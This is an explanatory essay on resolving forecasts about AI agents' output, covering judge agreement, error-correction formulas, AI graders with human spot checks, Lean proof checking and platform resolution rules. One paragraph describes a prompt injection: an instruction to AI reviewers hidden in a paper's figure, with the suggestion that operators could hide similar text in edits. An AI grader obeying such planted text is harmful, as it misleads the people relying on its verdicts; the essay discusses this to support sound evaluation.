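Now suppose two reviewers check the 50 busy-page edits. Each finds three unsound edits, but only one edit is on both lists. They agree on 46 out of 50, which is again 92%, but chance alone would produce 89%, so kappa is only 0.29. The low kappa correctly reflects that the reviewers have not agreed on which edits are bad, but one more shared failure would change it a lot.

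Published figures cover a similar range. Barnett's *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined whether later code changes fixed faults in earlier ones. Human judges reached a kappa of 0.77 with each other, and a language model reached 0.78. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), two people sorted survey answers using 38 labels and averaged only 0.28, partly because many of the labels were rare.

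Barnett's study followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from humans in the same projects, and found that the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. People and a model confirmed each fix, which makes this better evidence than a keyword search of developers' messages. But the result still depends on somebody noticing the fault, and developers may look harder at code from agents.

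When two judges disagree, a third can break the tie, as long as the resolver keeps the original verdicts. Judges can agree often and still be wrong, since both may accept a plausible sentence without opening the source. To measure their accuracy, the resolver has to test them on edits whose quality is already known.

### Correcting for judges' mistakes

Two numbers describe how accurate a judge is. *Sensitivity* is the chance that the judge passes a sound edit, and *specificity* is the chance that the judge fails an unsound one. (Medical writers use the same words with illness as the thing to be detected.) The share of edits that judges pass is made up of sound edits they rightly passed and unsound ones they let through:

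observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Suppose the judges of the thousand edits have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The observed share in the audit was 74.8%, so the corrected share is (0.748 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.548 / 0.75, or 73.1%.

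The correction is small because the judges' two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. They pass a fifth of the unsound edits and reject a twentieth of the sound ones, so the mistakes cancel exactly when 80% of the edits are sound. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that imperfect judges overrate work below a balance point like this one and underrate work above it. The underrating matters for a forecast with a high threshold. If exactly 90% of an agent's edits were sound, these judges would pass only 87.5% of all its edits, and a resolver who used that uncorrected figure would wrongly answer no.

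The resolver has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and this adds uncertainty. They need some edits that specialists have checked very thoroughly, or edits with errors planted in the judges' copies, mixed in with the rest. Lee and colleagues give a standard error for the corrected share *t*, which in this notation is

√[*V* + (1 − *t*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + *t*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] / (sens + spec − 1)

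where *V* is the squared standard error of the observed share, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of known unsound and known sound edits used to test the judges. With 50 of each, the standard error rises from 3.1 points to 5.5, and the 95% interval widens from 69–81% to 62–84%. The forecast of 90% still fails.

METR's adjustment for strict maintainers is a special case of the correction. METR divided the rate at which maintainers accepted an agent's patches by 68%, their acceptance rate for human patches, so an agent with 34% acceptance scored 50%. The formula gives the same result with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. This amounts to assuming that all the human patches were good and that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the agent's corrected score would be 41%.

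The correction can also magnify errors in the observed share. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures how well a judge can tell good work from bad and is zero for a judge who tosses a coin. A one-point error in the observed share moves the corrected share by 1.3 points when this denominator is 0.75, and by five points when it is 0.2.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates measured on one model's work may not hold for another's. One AI judge scored 0.38 on this measure for biology answers from the model Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A comparison that used one model's error rates for both ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Lee and colleagues favour the formula because it still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, but this requires the judge's error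 rates to stay the same, and in Fiedler's example they didn't. The safest course is to test the judges on work from the agent in the forecast, and separately on any human work used for comparison.

### Letting an AI grade every edit

Language models can now do much of this judging. A resolver could have one compare all 800 quiet-page edits with their sources in an afternoon, but should not simply report the share of edits it passes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating a model's labels as direct observations produces too many false findings.

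Even a good grader can greatly overestimate how common something rare is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of a paper were similar, over 65,704 pairs. In a test on 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. If a grader with these error rates called 5% of all pairs similar, the true share estimated by the correction formula would be only about 2%, because false positives from the many dissimilar pairs would outnumber the real matches.

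*Prediction-powered inference* is a way to use the AI's verdicts without trusting them. The AI grades everything, people check a random part of it, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the AI's overall figure. For an AI grader, the estimate in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) amounts to

estimated share = AI's pass rate on all the work + (people's pass rate − AI's pass rate, both on the checked part)

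Suppose the AI passes 640 of the 800 quiet-page edits, or 80%. On the 150 that people also checked, the verdicts were:

| | People: sound | People: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passed | 102 | 21 | 123 |
| AI failed | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Total | 105 | 45 | 150 |

The AI passed 82% of these edits and people passed 70%, so the estimate for all 800 is 80% + (70% − 82%) = 68%. This AI is a poor grader that missed almost half of the unsound edits, but using its grades still reduces the standard error to 3.1 points, from 3.7 for the human checks alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses this kind of gain as an effective sample size. Here, 150 human checks combined with the AI's grades are as precise as about 216 human checks alone, which saves five and a half hours at five minutes a check.

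The estimate is unbiased however bad the AI grader is, because people measure the grader's bias on a random sample. A very bad grader could still make the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the AI's verdicts by a tuning factor. A factor of zero removes the AI's influence, and a well-chosen factor makes the estimate at least as precise as the human checks alone. In the example, the best factor is about 0.72, and the estimate becomes 68.6%.

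The Rogan–Gladen formula does worse with the same table. It gives 66%, with a standard error of 5.4 points, so the resolver would have been better off ignoring the AI. Fiedler likewise found that the tuned version of prediction-powered inference held up better than Rogan–Gladen as judges got worse. The tuned version is the better method when people can check a random sample of the batch. Rogan–Gladen is more useful for correcting for those people's own errors, since nobody has a random sample of edits with verdicts more reliable than theirs.

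A random sample can contain few of the mistakes that matter most. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?*, 13% of postings have a certain feature, and the AI misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of the misses, and the precision of the corrected figure depends on them. In the study's own application, fixing the misses removed all of the bias, while fixing the false alarms removed none. If an AI grader passes most of an agent's edits, the resolver should therefore have people check many of the passed edits, because the undetected errors are among them.

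People also try to influence AI graders. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes a scientific paper with an instruction for AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The instruction was to be balanced but ultimately positive. A journal published the paper, which the publisher has since retracted. An agent's operator could hide similar instructions in edits. If this were common, the random human checks would capture its effect along with the grader's other biases, but a sample of 150 could easily miss it if only five of 800 edits contained such instructions.

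### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the judging with almost no error. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the last. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains what such a check establishes about the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026.

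About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew within a day did not, and no others had been withdrawn five weeks later. A survival rate of 99.6% is a weak reason to trust the other papers without Lean code, since few people can judge any one of them. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

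When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is true, and nobody has to read the proof. Lean did have a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, but such bugs are rare, and anyone can rerun a proof after a fix. The judge still has to run the code, which can take a powerful computer. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The judge should also check the code for gaps, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or assume a result as an extra axiom.

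A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem. Xena's example is a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. Stating something easier than the real problem is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

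Someone who knows Lean can usually check a statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, currently needs more than 10,000 lines outside Lean's standard, expert-checked library. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's AI has proved in Lean, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who had carefully checked them all. Still, the proof is itself good evidence that these definitions are right. The theorem gives a complete list of certain objects, so an error in defining one of them would probably have made the statement false and impossible to prove. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, also warns that a human needs to verify that the formal statements match the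 informal ones.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's author suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were finished. He also has no reason to think that the remaining checks will fail, though for many of the papers nobody has done them yet.

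A resolver judging whether at least 90% of such manuscripts are sound therefore needs three strata, because some of the Lean code covers only part of a paper:

| Manuscripts | What a person must check |
|---|---|
| Lean proof of the main theorem | The code runs without gaps, and the statement and its definitions match the problem |
| Lean proof of part of the paper | The same for that part, then every step from there to the main theorem |
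| No Lean code | The whole argument, including results it takes from other manuscripts |

The first group is easy enough to check in large numbers, perhaps completely. The resolver should spend most of the expert time on random samples from the other two, and weight each group's results by its size. Reading only the Lean-backed papers would be easier, but they are probably better than the rest and so unrepresentative.

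A specialist can take weeks to read one research proof, so even 29 are a lot. The resolver can have an AI try to prove each sampled paper's main theorem in Lean, so that a person has to read only its Lean statement. If the AI succeeds, the theorem is true, though the paper's own argument may still contain a gap that the new proof avoided. If the AI fails, the paper may be wrong or just hard to formalise, and a mathematician has to read it, because dropping such papers would leave mostly the proofs that were easiest to check.

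## Resolving the question and writing a better one

The audit showed that about 75% of the thousand edits were sound, so a resolver with its results can answer no. Most resolvers have no audit, only a question that somebody else wrote and a count of surviving edits, while forecasters wait for their scores.

Those scores can depend entirely on how the resolver treats unread work. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gave an 80% chance that at least 90% of the edits would be sound, and another gave 30%. They score 0.04 and 0.49 if the question resolves yes, but 0.64 and 0.09 if it resolves no, so the first forecaster does better under yes and the second under no.

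| What the resolver does | Outcome | Score at 80% | Score at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts surviving edits | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Counts only edits that someone checked and kept | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Uses an audit | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Resolves to a probability, such as 50% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Waits | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Annuls the question | None | None | None |

### Choosing how to resolve an existing question

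How to resolve the question depends first on its wording. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* distinguishes *ambiguous* questions, which leave it unclear how they should resolve, from *misaligned* ones, which are clear but measure something other than what the asker cares about. If the criteria define a sound edit as one still standing after 90 days, the question is misaligned but clear, and the resolver should count the surviving edits and answer yes. Forecasters who read the criteria carefully were predicting survival, and it would be unfair to score them on something else.

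Metaculus takes this view. It compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can, even if the question's background section suggests otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* observed that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the obvious answer because of what most people would call a technicality. A resolver who has to answer yes on a survival count can at least state beside the result that nobody checked the edits, so that readers don't take the answer as evidence of quality.

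The resolver has more freedom if the criteria require 90% of the edits to be sound but don't specify how to check this. When a source of evidence proves inadequate, Metaculus' administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question is specifically about that source. An audit seems a fair replacement for a survival count that was only a means of judging quality.

Manifold leaves the choice to the question creator's judgment. Under its moderator guide, moderators should not overturn a resolution that can be defended, "even if poorly". They would therefore probably let a resolution stand whether the creator counted survivors or paid for an audit. Traders who care about the difference should ask the creator before they bet. Forecasters on Metaculus should also raise unclear criteria while a question is open, because administrators demand stronger evidence for such a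 complaint if nobody raised it then.

Counting only checked work as successful penalises work in quiet places. Even if someone had checked every surviving edit on the busy pages, only 210 of the thousand edits would qualify, made up of those 190 and the 20 on quiet pages that people are known to have checked and kept. The question would resolve to no, however good the other edits were. Leaving the unchecked edits out of the calculation would introduce verification bias.

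A resolver who is unsure can say so by resolving to a probability. Manifold allows this but recommends it only with a good justification. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one user argued that, when a market's creator has disappeared, "we don't know" is a different answer from cancelling the market. The user preferred a fair estimate of the probability of yes, perhaps the market price from before anyone knew of the problem, since traders could manipulate a later price.

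A resolver can make two mistakes in doing this for the thousand edits. The first is to confuse the share of sound edits with the probability that the forecast came true. If an audit found that 75% of the edits were sound and the resolver resolved the question to 75%, a forecaster who had said 80% would get a nearly perfect score, even though the audit shows that the claim was almost certainly false.

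Without an audit, the probability also depends on the resolver's guess about how many errors editors catch. The forecast comes true only if they catch at least half. A resolver who started with no opinion and relied only on the 2007 experiment with planted fibs, where editors dealt with 10 of 28, would put the chance of that at about 7%. A resolver who thought editors would catch many more errors in 90 days than in that experiment's 48 hours might say 60%. The forecaster at 80% beats the one at 30% whenever the question resolves above 55%, so these two resolvers would pick different winners.

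Waiting makes sense when evidence is coming, for example from an audit in progress. Manifold's guide lets moderators wait a couple of months for a creator to respond if the alternative is cancelling. But waiting for readers to find errors on a page that gets five views in 90 days is mostly a waste of time. Resolving now and correcting later may not work either. Metaculus can change a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time, but an audit a year later is new information. A question writer who wants a later audit to count should say so at the start, as some election questions allow a change if the final count differs from the first call.

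The remaining option is to leave the question unscored, for which Metaculus has two categories. A question resolves as *Ambiguous* when the facts are unclear, including when there isn't enough information. It is *Annulled* when the facts are clear but the question is flawed. If nobody can audit the thousand edits, and the criteria don't make survival the test, Ambiguous is the right resolution, because the meaning of "90% sound" is clear but nobody knows whether the edits reached it. On Manifold, canceling a market returns the traders' play money, but only moderators and staff can do it.

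An AI resolver may fail to annul questions that should be annulled. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents resolved 1,499 questions. The three main agents, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, would not have annulled any. A human expert who checked 100 questions found three that needed annulling, all because a data source was unavailable. The agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Newer models may do better, but it is still worth asking an AI resolver separately whether the required evidence exists.

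Annulment can also encourage forecasters to overstate probabilities. If a question can realistically end only in yes or annulment, someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance loses nothing by forecasting 99%, because the forecast will be scored only if the event happened. Metaculus warns question writers about this. Questions about unnoticed AI work are particularly prone to the problem, since someone may eventually reveal a success but nobody can easily prove there wasn't one.

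### Successes that nobody documented

A resolver who insists on documents can make the opposite error and resolve no on something that happened. Metaculus acknowledges that a high burden of proof, or a need for extensive research, tips a question towards no. It sometimes accepts such questions if they have a clear path to resolving either way. Manifold's *Will a giant English encyclopedia exceeding 50 billion words be created* resolves no if nobody provides the required evidence by the deadline. That rule is reasonable for an encyclopedia so large that it would be hard to overlook, but less reasonable for something people do at home.

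In August, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had given about an 80% chance that an AI could organise a child's birthday party with around 20 guests. It would have to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food, cake and decorations, while keeping to a budget and meeting everyone's dietary restrictions.

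Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring, and their answers about the party differed. Anthropic's Fable answered that it had probably happened already without anyone documenting it publicly, while OpenAI's Sol answered that it probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer because, although every component seemed to be there, she wasn't seeing anyone do it. She also thought an agent might manage the whole job if someone put in more effort and money than a children's party is worth, so she called the result unclear. Her forecast was 80%, so her Brier score would be 0.04 if Fable was right and 0.64 if Sol was.

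The prediction is hard to resolve partly because it was about what AI could do, and an AI may be able to organise a party even if no parent has asked it to. Cotra partly foresaw this in January, when she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that some of the tasks would be hard to test directly and that for those she would rely on friends who understood current AI well. That is reasonable for a personal blog, but on a forecasting platform other forecasters would want to know who the friends were.

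She had no such trouble with a harder task, organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had given a probability of about 20%. Because there is money in wedding planning, she was sure she would have heard about the first wedding that an AI planned from start to finish. A success was more likely to become public for the wedding than for the party. Suppose she had a 50% chance of hearing about an AI-planned party and a 90% chance of hearing about an AI-planned wedding. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of the party from 80% to 67%, and that of the wedding from 20% to about 2%. A resolver would therefore have good grounds for answering no on the wedding, but not on the party.

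Public claims of success need checking too. Another of Cotra's predictions was a coherent four-minute video made from a one-paragraph prompt. Several start-ups seemed to offer this, and Fable at first thought an AI had done it. When Cotra asked the models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. The models also pointed to visual novels sold on the games store Steam and advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected most of those had involved more human help than her prediction allowed, but thought a good agent could probably meet her criteria.

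She had also given about a 20% chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told her that agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Their doubt about the writing has looked weaker since October, when OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts. Someone scoring their own predictions can go by the spirit of a question and explain why, but a resolver bound by written criteria usually can't.

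The best way to avoid denying successes that nobody documented is to run a trial. Someone gives an agent the task, with a budget similar to what a person would charge, and publishes the full record. One success shows that an AI can do the task, but not how reliably.

### A model clause

Question writers can avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance who will check the work and how. This clause is for a forecast like the one about the thousand edits, where the encyclopedia has agreed to take part.

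| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 90% of the edits the agent makes in March 2027 will be sound. An edit is sound if its cited source supports every claim in it and it belongs in the article. |
| List of attempts | All edits from the accounts that the operator names before March 1, including edits that someone later removes. The resolver copies them daily from the site's own record. Successive saves to one page on one day count as one edit. |
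| Minimum scrutiny | An edit counts as sound only after a judge has read its source. Survival does not count as a check. |
| Audit sample | 200 edits, drawn at random after March 31, with busy and quiet pages represented in proportion to their numbers of edits. The starting value for the draw comes from a named public lottery. |
| Judges | Two people with no forecast on the question and no tie to the operator judge every edit separately, and a third settles disagreements. They also judge 50 human edits from the same pages, and see no names or outcomes. |
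| Threshold | Yes if the judges find at least 180 of the 200 sound, otherwise no. |
| Payer | A named sponsor deposits the judges' fee before the question opens. The fee is the same whatever they find. |
| Fallback | If the judges cannot assess some edits, the question resolves only if counting them all as sound and all as unsound gives the same answer. Otherwise, or if there are fewer than 200 edits or no published audit by June 30, it is annulled. |

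The first line uses one of the four possible claims, that the work is sound. A writer who only wants to know whether a project will merge the code can ask that instead and drop most of the rest.

The threshold gives about equal weight to wrongly passing an agent and wrongly failing one. If the agent makes 1,000 edits and the judges are accurate, an agent with 95% sound edits will almost certainly pass, and one with 85% has about a 2% chance. An agent at exactly 90% has roughly an even chance, which is unavoidable with any sample. A stricter rule, such as requiring 95% confidence that at least 90% are sound, would fail the agent when the evidence is unclear. That may be appropriate when someone plans to rely on its work, but then the headline question should be whether the audit will *demonstrate* that at least 90% of the edits are sound.

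The question resolves on the judges' verdicts, so forecasters have to consider that the judges may be strict. The 50 human edits will show afterwards whether they were.

The clause would need some adjustment for Metaculus, whose guidelines allow only its administrators to resolve questions. The judges would publish a table of verdicts, and an administrator would only need to read the total, which fits easily within the usual limit of about 15 minutes. For questions it expects to be among the most important 1%, Metaculus can also appoint a *Resolution Council*, a person or group authorized to decide the answer.

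### How three Manifold questions compare

Some questions on Manifold already include parts of this clause. The one about an AI-written competitor to Wikipedia requires a random sample of at least 100 articles. The question's creator must prefer the competitor's article to the late-2024 Wikipedia version at least 65% of the time, judging by usefulness, accuracy, thoroughness, readability and balance. This tests the quality of the articles, regardless of whether the competitor is popular or survives.

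But the creator is the only judge, and the criteria don't require hiding which article is which. "At least 100" also allows someone to keep sampling after a disappointing result, so an exact number would be better. With exactly 100 articles, a competitor that the creator would prefer 60% of the time in the long run would have about an 18% chance of passing. The criteria don't specify what happens if nobody makes the comparisons.

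Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* uses a panel of three judges who have studied philosophy. Each reads summaries of three ideas from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI, and ranks them by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with each idea. At least two judges must rank the AI's idea above last place.

If the AI's ideas were as good as the others, each judge would rank them last a quarter of the time, and the AI would pass about 84% of the time. If they were clearly worse, so that each judge ranked them last 70% of the time, the AI would still pass about 22% of the time. That is decent for such a small panel. However, the creator picks the AI's ideas to maximise its chance of success, so a pass would show what an AI can produce when a person chooses its best work, not how good its ideas usually are.

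The third question, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, resolves yes if an AI system does so. If none does, and no negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025, it resolves to the creator's own probability that an existing AI could do it with four months of one engineer's time. This fallback deals with undocumented successes better than an automatic no, and traders know about it in advance, but it means they are partly betting on what the creator will believe. One commenter put the probability at 90% when the market was at about 47%.

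The creator promised not to trade on that question, and later regretted the promise. Resolvers who also forecast are in a similar position. At the AI Futures Project, the staff member in charge of resolving a survey of AI forecasts took part in it but agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity removes the public credit for a high score, but not the temptation to prove oneself right. When a question depends on judgment as much as one about the quality of edits does, it is safer for the judges not to forecast at all.

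### Forecasting thousands of claims and testing a few

The model clause uses 200 checks to resolve one question. A research programme called SCORE spread a similar number over about 3,000 questions. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded SCORE to find out how far people can trust published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Forecasters estimated the chance that each finding would *replicate*, meaning that researchers who repeated the study with new data would get a statistically significant result in the same direction (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). Other teams would test only about 5% of the findings.

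Cost was the main reason for testing so few findings. In the discussion under Dreber's invitation *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a member of the forecasting team estimated about $10,000 for a full replication and $660 for a forecast, mostly in salaries. At those prices, testing 3,000 findings would cost $30 million. Forecasting all of them and testing 200 would cost about $4 million.

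But if only a few findings are tested, traders earn nothing from correct forecasts on the rest, and they will neglect those if they can guess which ones they are. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a solution called a *decision market*. Every finding has a known chance of being tested, and the payout is divided by that chance. If the chance is 5%, a contract that would normally pay $1 pays $20 when the finding is tested and nothing when it isn't. On average it is still worth $1, so traders have as much reason to forecast one finding carefully as another.

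The same scaling helps if organisers use the forecasts to decide what to test. Without it, traders could push prices up or down to get the findings on which they stood to win most tested. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried this kind of selection in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. SCORE used a stratified random sample, which is simpler and gives an estimate for the whole collection.

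The results of the tests would take at least a year, so Liu and colleagues also wanted a way to reward forecasters earlier. They used a *surrogate scoring rule*, which scores forecasts against an unreliable stand-in for the truth and corrects for its errors. Let *a* be the chance that the stand-in gives yes when the truth is no, and *b* the chance that it gives no when the truth is yes. Write *S*(yes) and *S*(no) for the Brier scores that a forecast would get under each answer. The corrected scores are

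if the stand-in gives yes: [(1 − *a*) × *S*(yes) − *b* × *S*(no)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

if the stand-in gives no: [(1 − *b*) × *S*(no) − *a* × *S*(yes)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Survival counts could be a stand-in of this kind. Suppose they give yes 30% of the time when the truth is no, and no 10% of the time when the truth is yes. The forecaster at 80% then scores −0.06 when the count gives yes and 0.94 when it gives no. If the truth is no, the average score is 0.3 × (−0.06) + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.64, which is the Brier score the forecaster would get if the question were resolved with the true answer.

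This works only on average, over many questions. On the thousand edits alone, the forecaster at 80% would get an excellent −0.06 for a forecast that was wrong. The method also requires knowing *a* and *b*, which for survival counts means auditing a good number of earlier questions. Liu and colleagues instead used the participants' forecasts both to build their stand-in and to estimate its error rates. Under their assumptions, the estimates improve as forecasts accumulate. But if nearly all forecasters overrated unread AI work in the same way, their forecasts would probably not reveal it.

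The programme's results came out in 2026. Researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers, and 49% replicated by the usual criterion, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In 2019, before forecasting any individual findings, participants in Gordon and colleagues' survey had predicted an overall rate of 49% on average. The average forecast was accurate, but participants had a good starting point because earlier projects had found similar rates.

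Forecasts of individual findings were less accurate. Mody and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* that the prediction markets classified about 73% of findings correctly, and a method based on group discussion 68%. They had only 37 replications to check this against, so the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 points either way. A programme that forecasts thousands of claims needs enough tests to show whether its forecasts are accurate.

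A platform could use this design for the 722 mathematics manuscripts by opening a question on each, having specialists read a random 5% (about 36), and scoring forecasters on those. The readings would also give a rough estimate of how many of the 722 are sound.

### The cost of checking

At five minutes an edit, two judges would need about 42 hours to check the 250 edits in the model clause. If they charged $40 an hour, that would cost around $1,700, plus a little for settling disagreements. A company or foundation that cares about the answer can afford that, but few people would pay it for a question with a dozen forecasters. It is better to resolve a small question by something easy to observe, such as whether a project merges the code, and to limit the headline to that.

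The agent's operator may be the only one willing to pay. This is acceptable if the operator can't choose the judges, see the sample before the agent finishes, or withhold the fee when the result is bad. The list of edits should also come from the site, because an operator who expected a bad result could otherwise hold back the records and get the question annulled.

Survival counts seem to take much less work, but an operator can raise them by choosing quiet pages. Under the detection probabilities assumed earlier, editors catch five of every six errors on busy pages and one in six on quiet pages. If an agent gets 30% of its edits wrong, 75% of its edits would survive on busy pages and it would miss a 90% threshold, while 95% would survive on quiet pages and it would pass.

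In both places, an audit would find that 70% of the edits were sound. The operator could still improve the result by giving the agent only easy work, such as correcting spelling. A question writer can prevent this by specifying the task, or by having the resolver assign pages at random from a published list.

Survival counts also leave volunteers to check the edits for somebody else's forecast, which they never agreed to do. If the volunteers don't check them, the count means little and their readers are left with the errors.

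Metaculus asks writers to avoid questions that would reward someone for interfering in the world in a harmful or illegal way. A question about how many of an agent's edits will survive on Wikipedia comes close to doing that, because the simplest way to influence the answer is to add more AI-written text, and Wikipedia's editors have adopted a guideline against most such text.

Question writers can ask a site's community for permission first, use work already on the site, or have the agent edit a private copy, as METR did for its blind review of code. A private copy can't show how the public would react, but the judges can assess the quality of the edits just as well. If the edits are on a live site, the judges should send its editors every error they find, and the operator should pay for the repairs.
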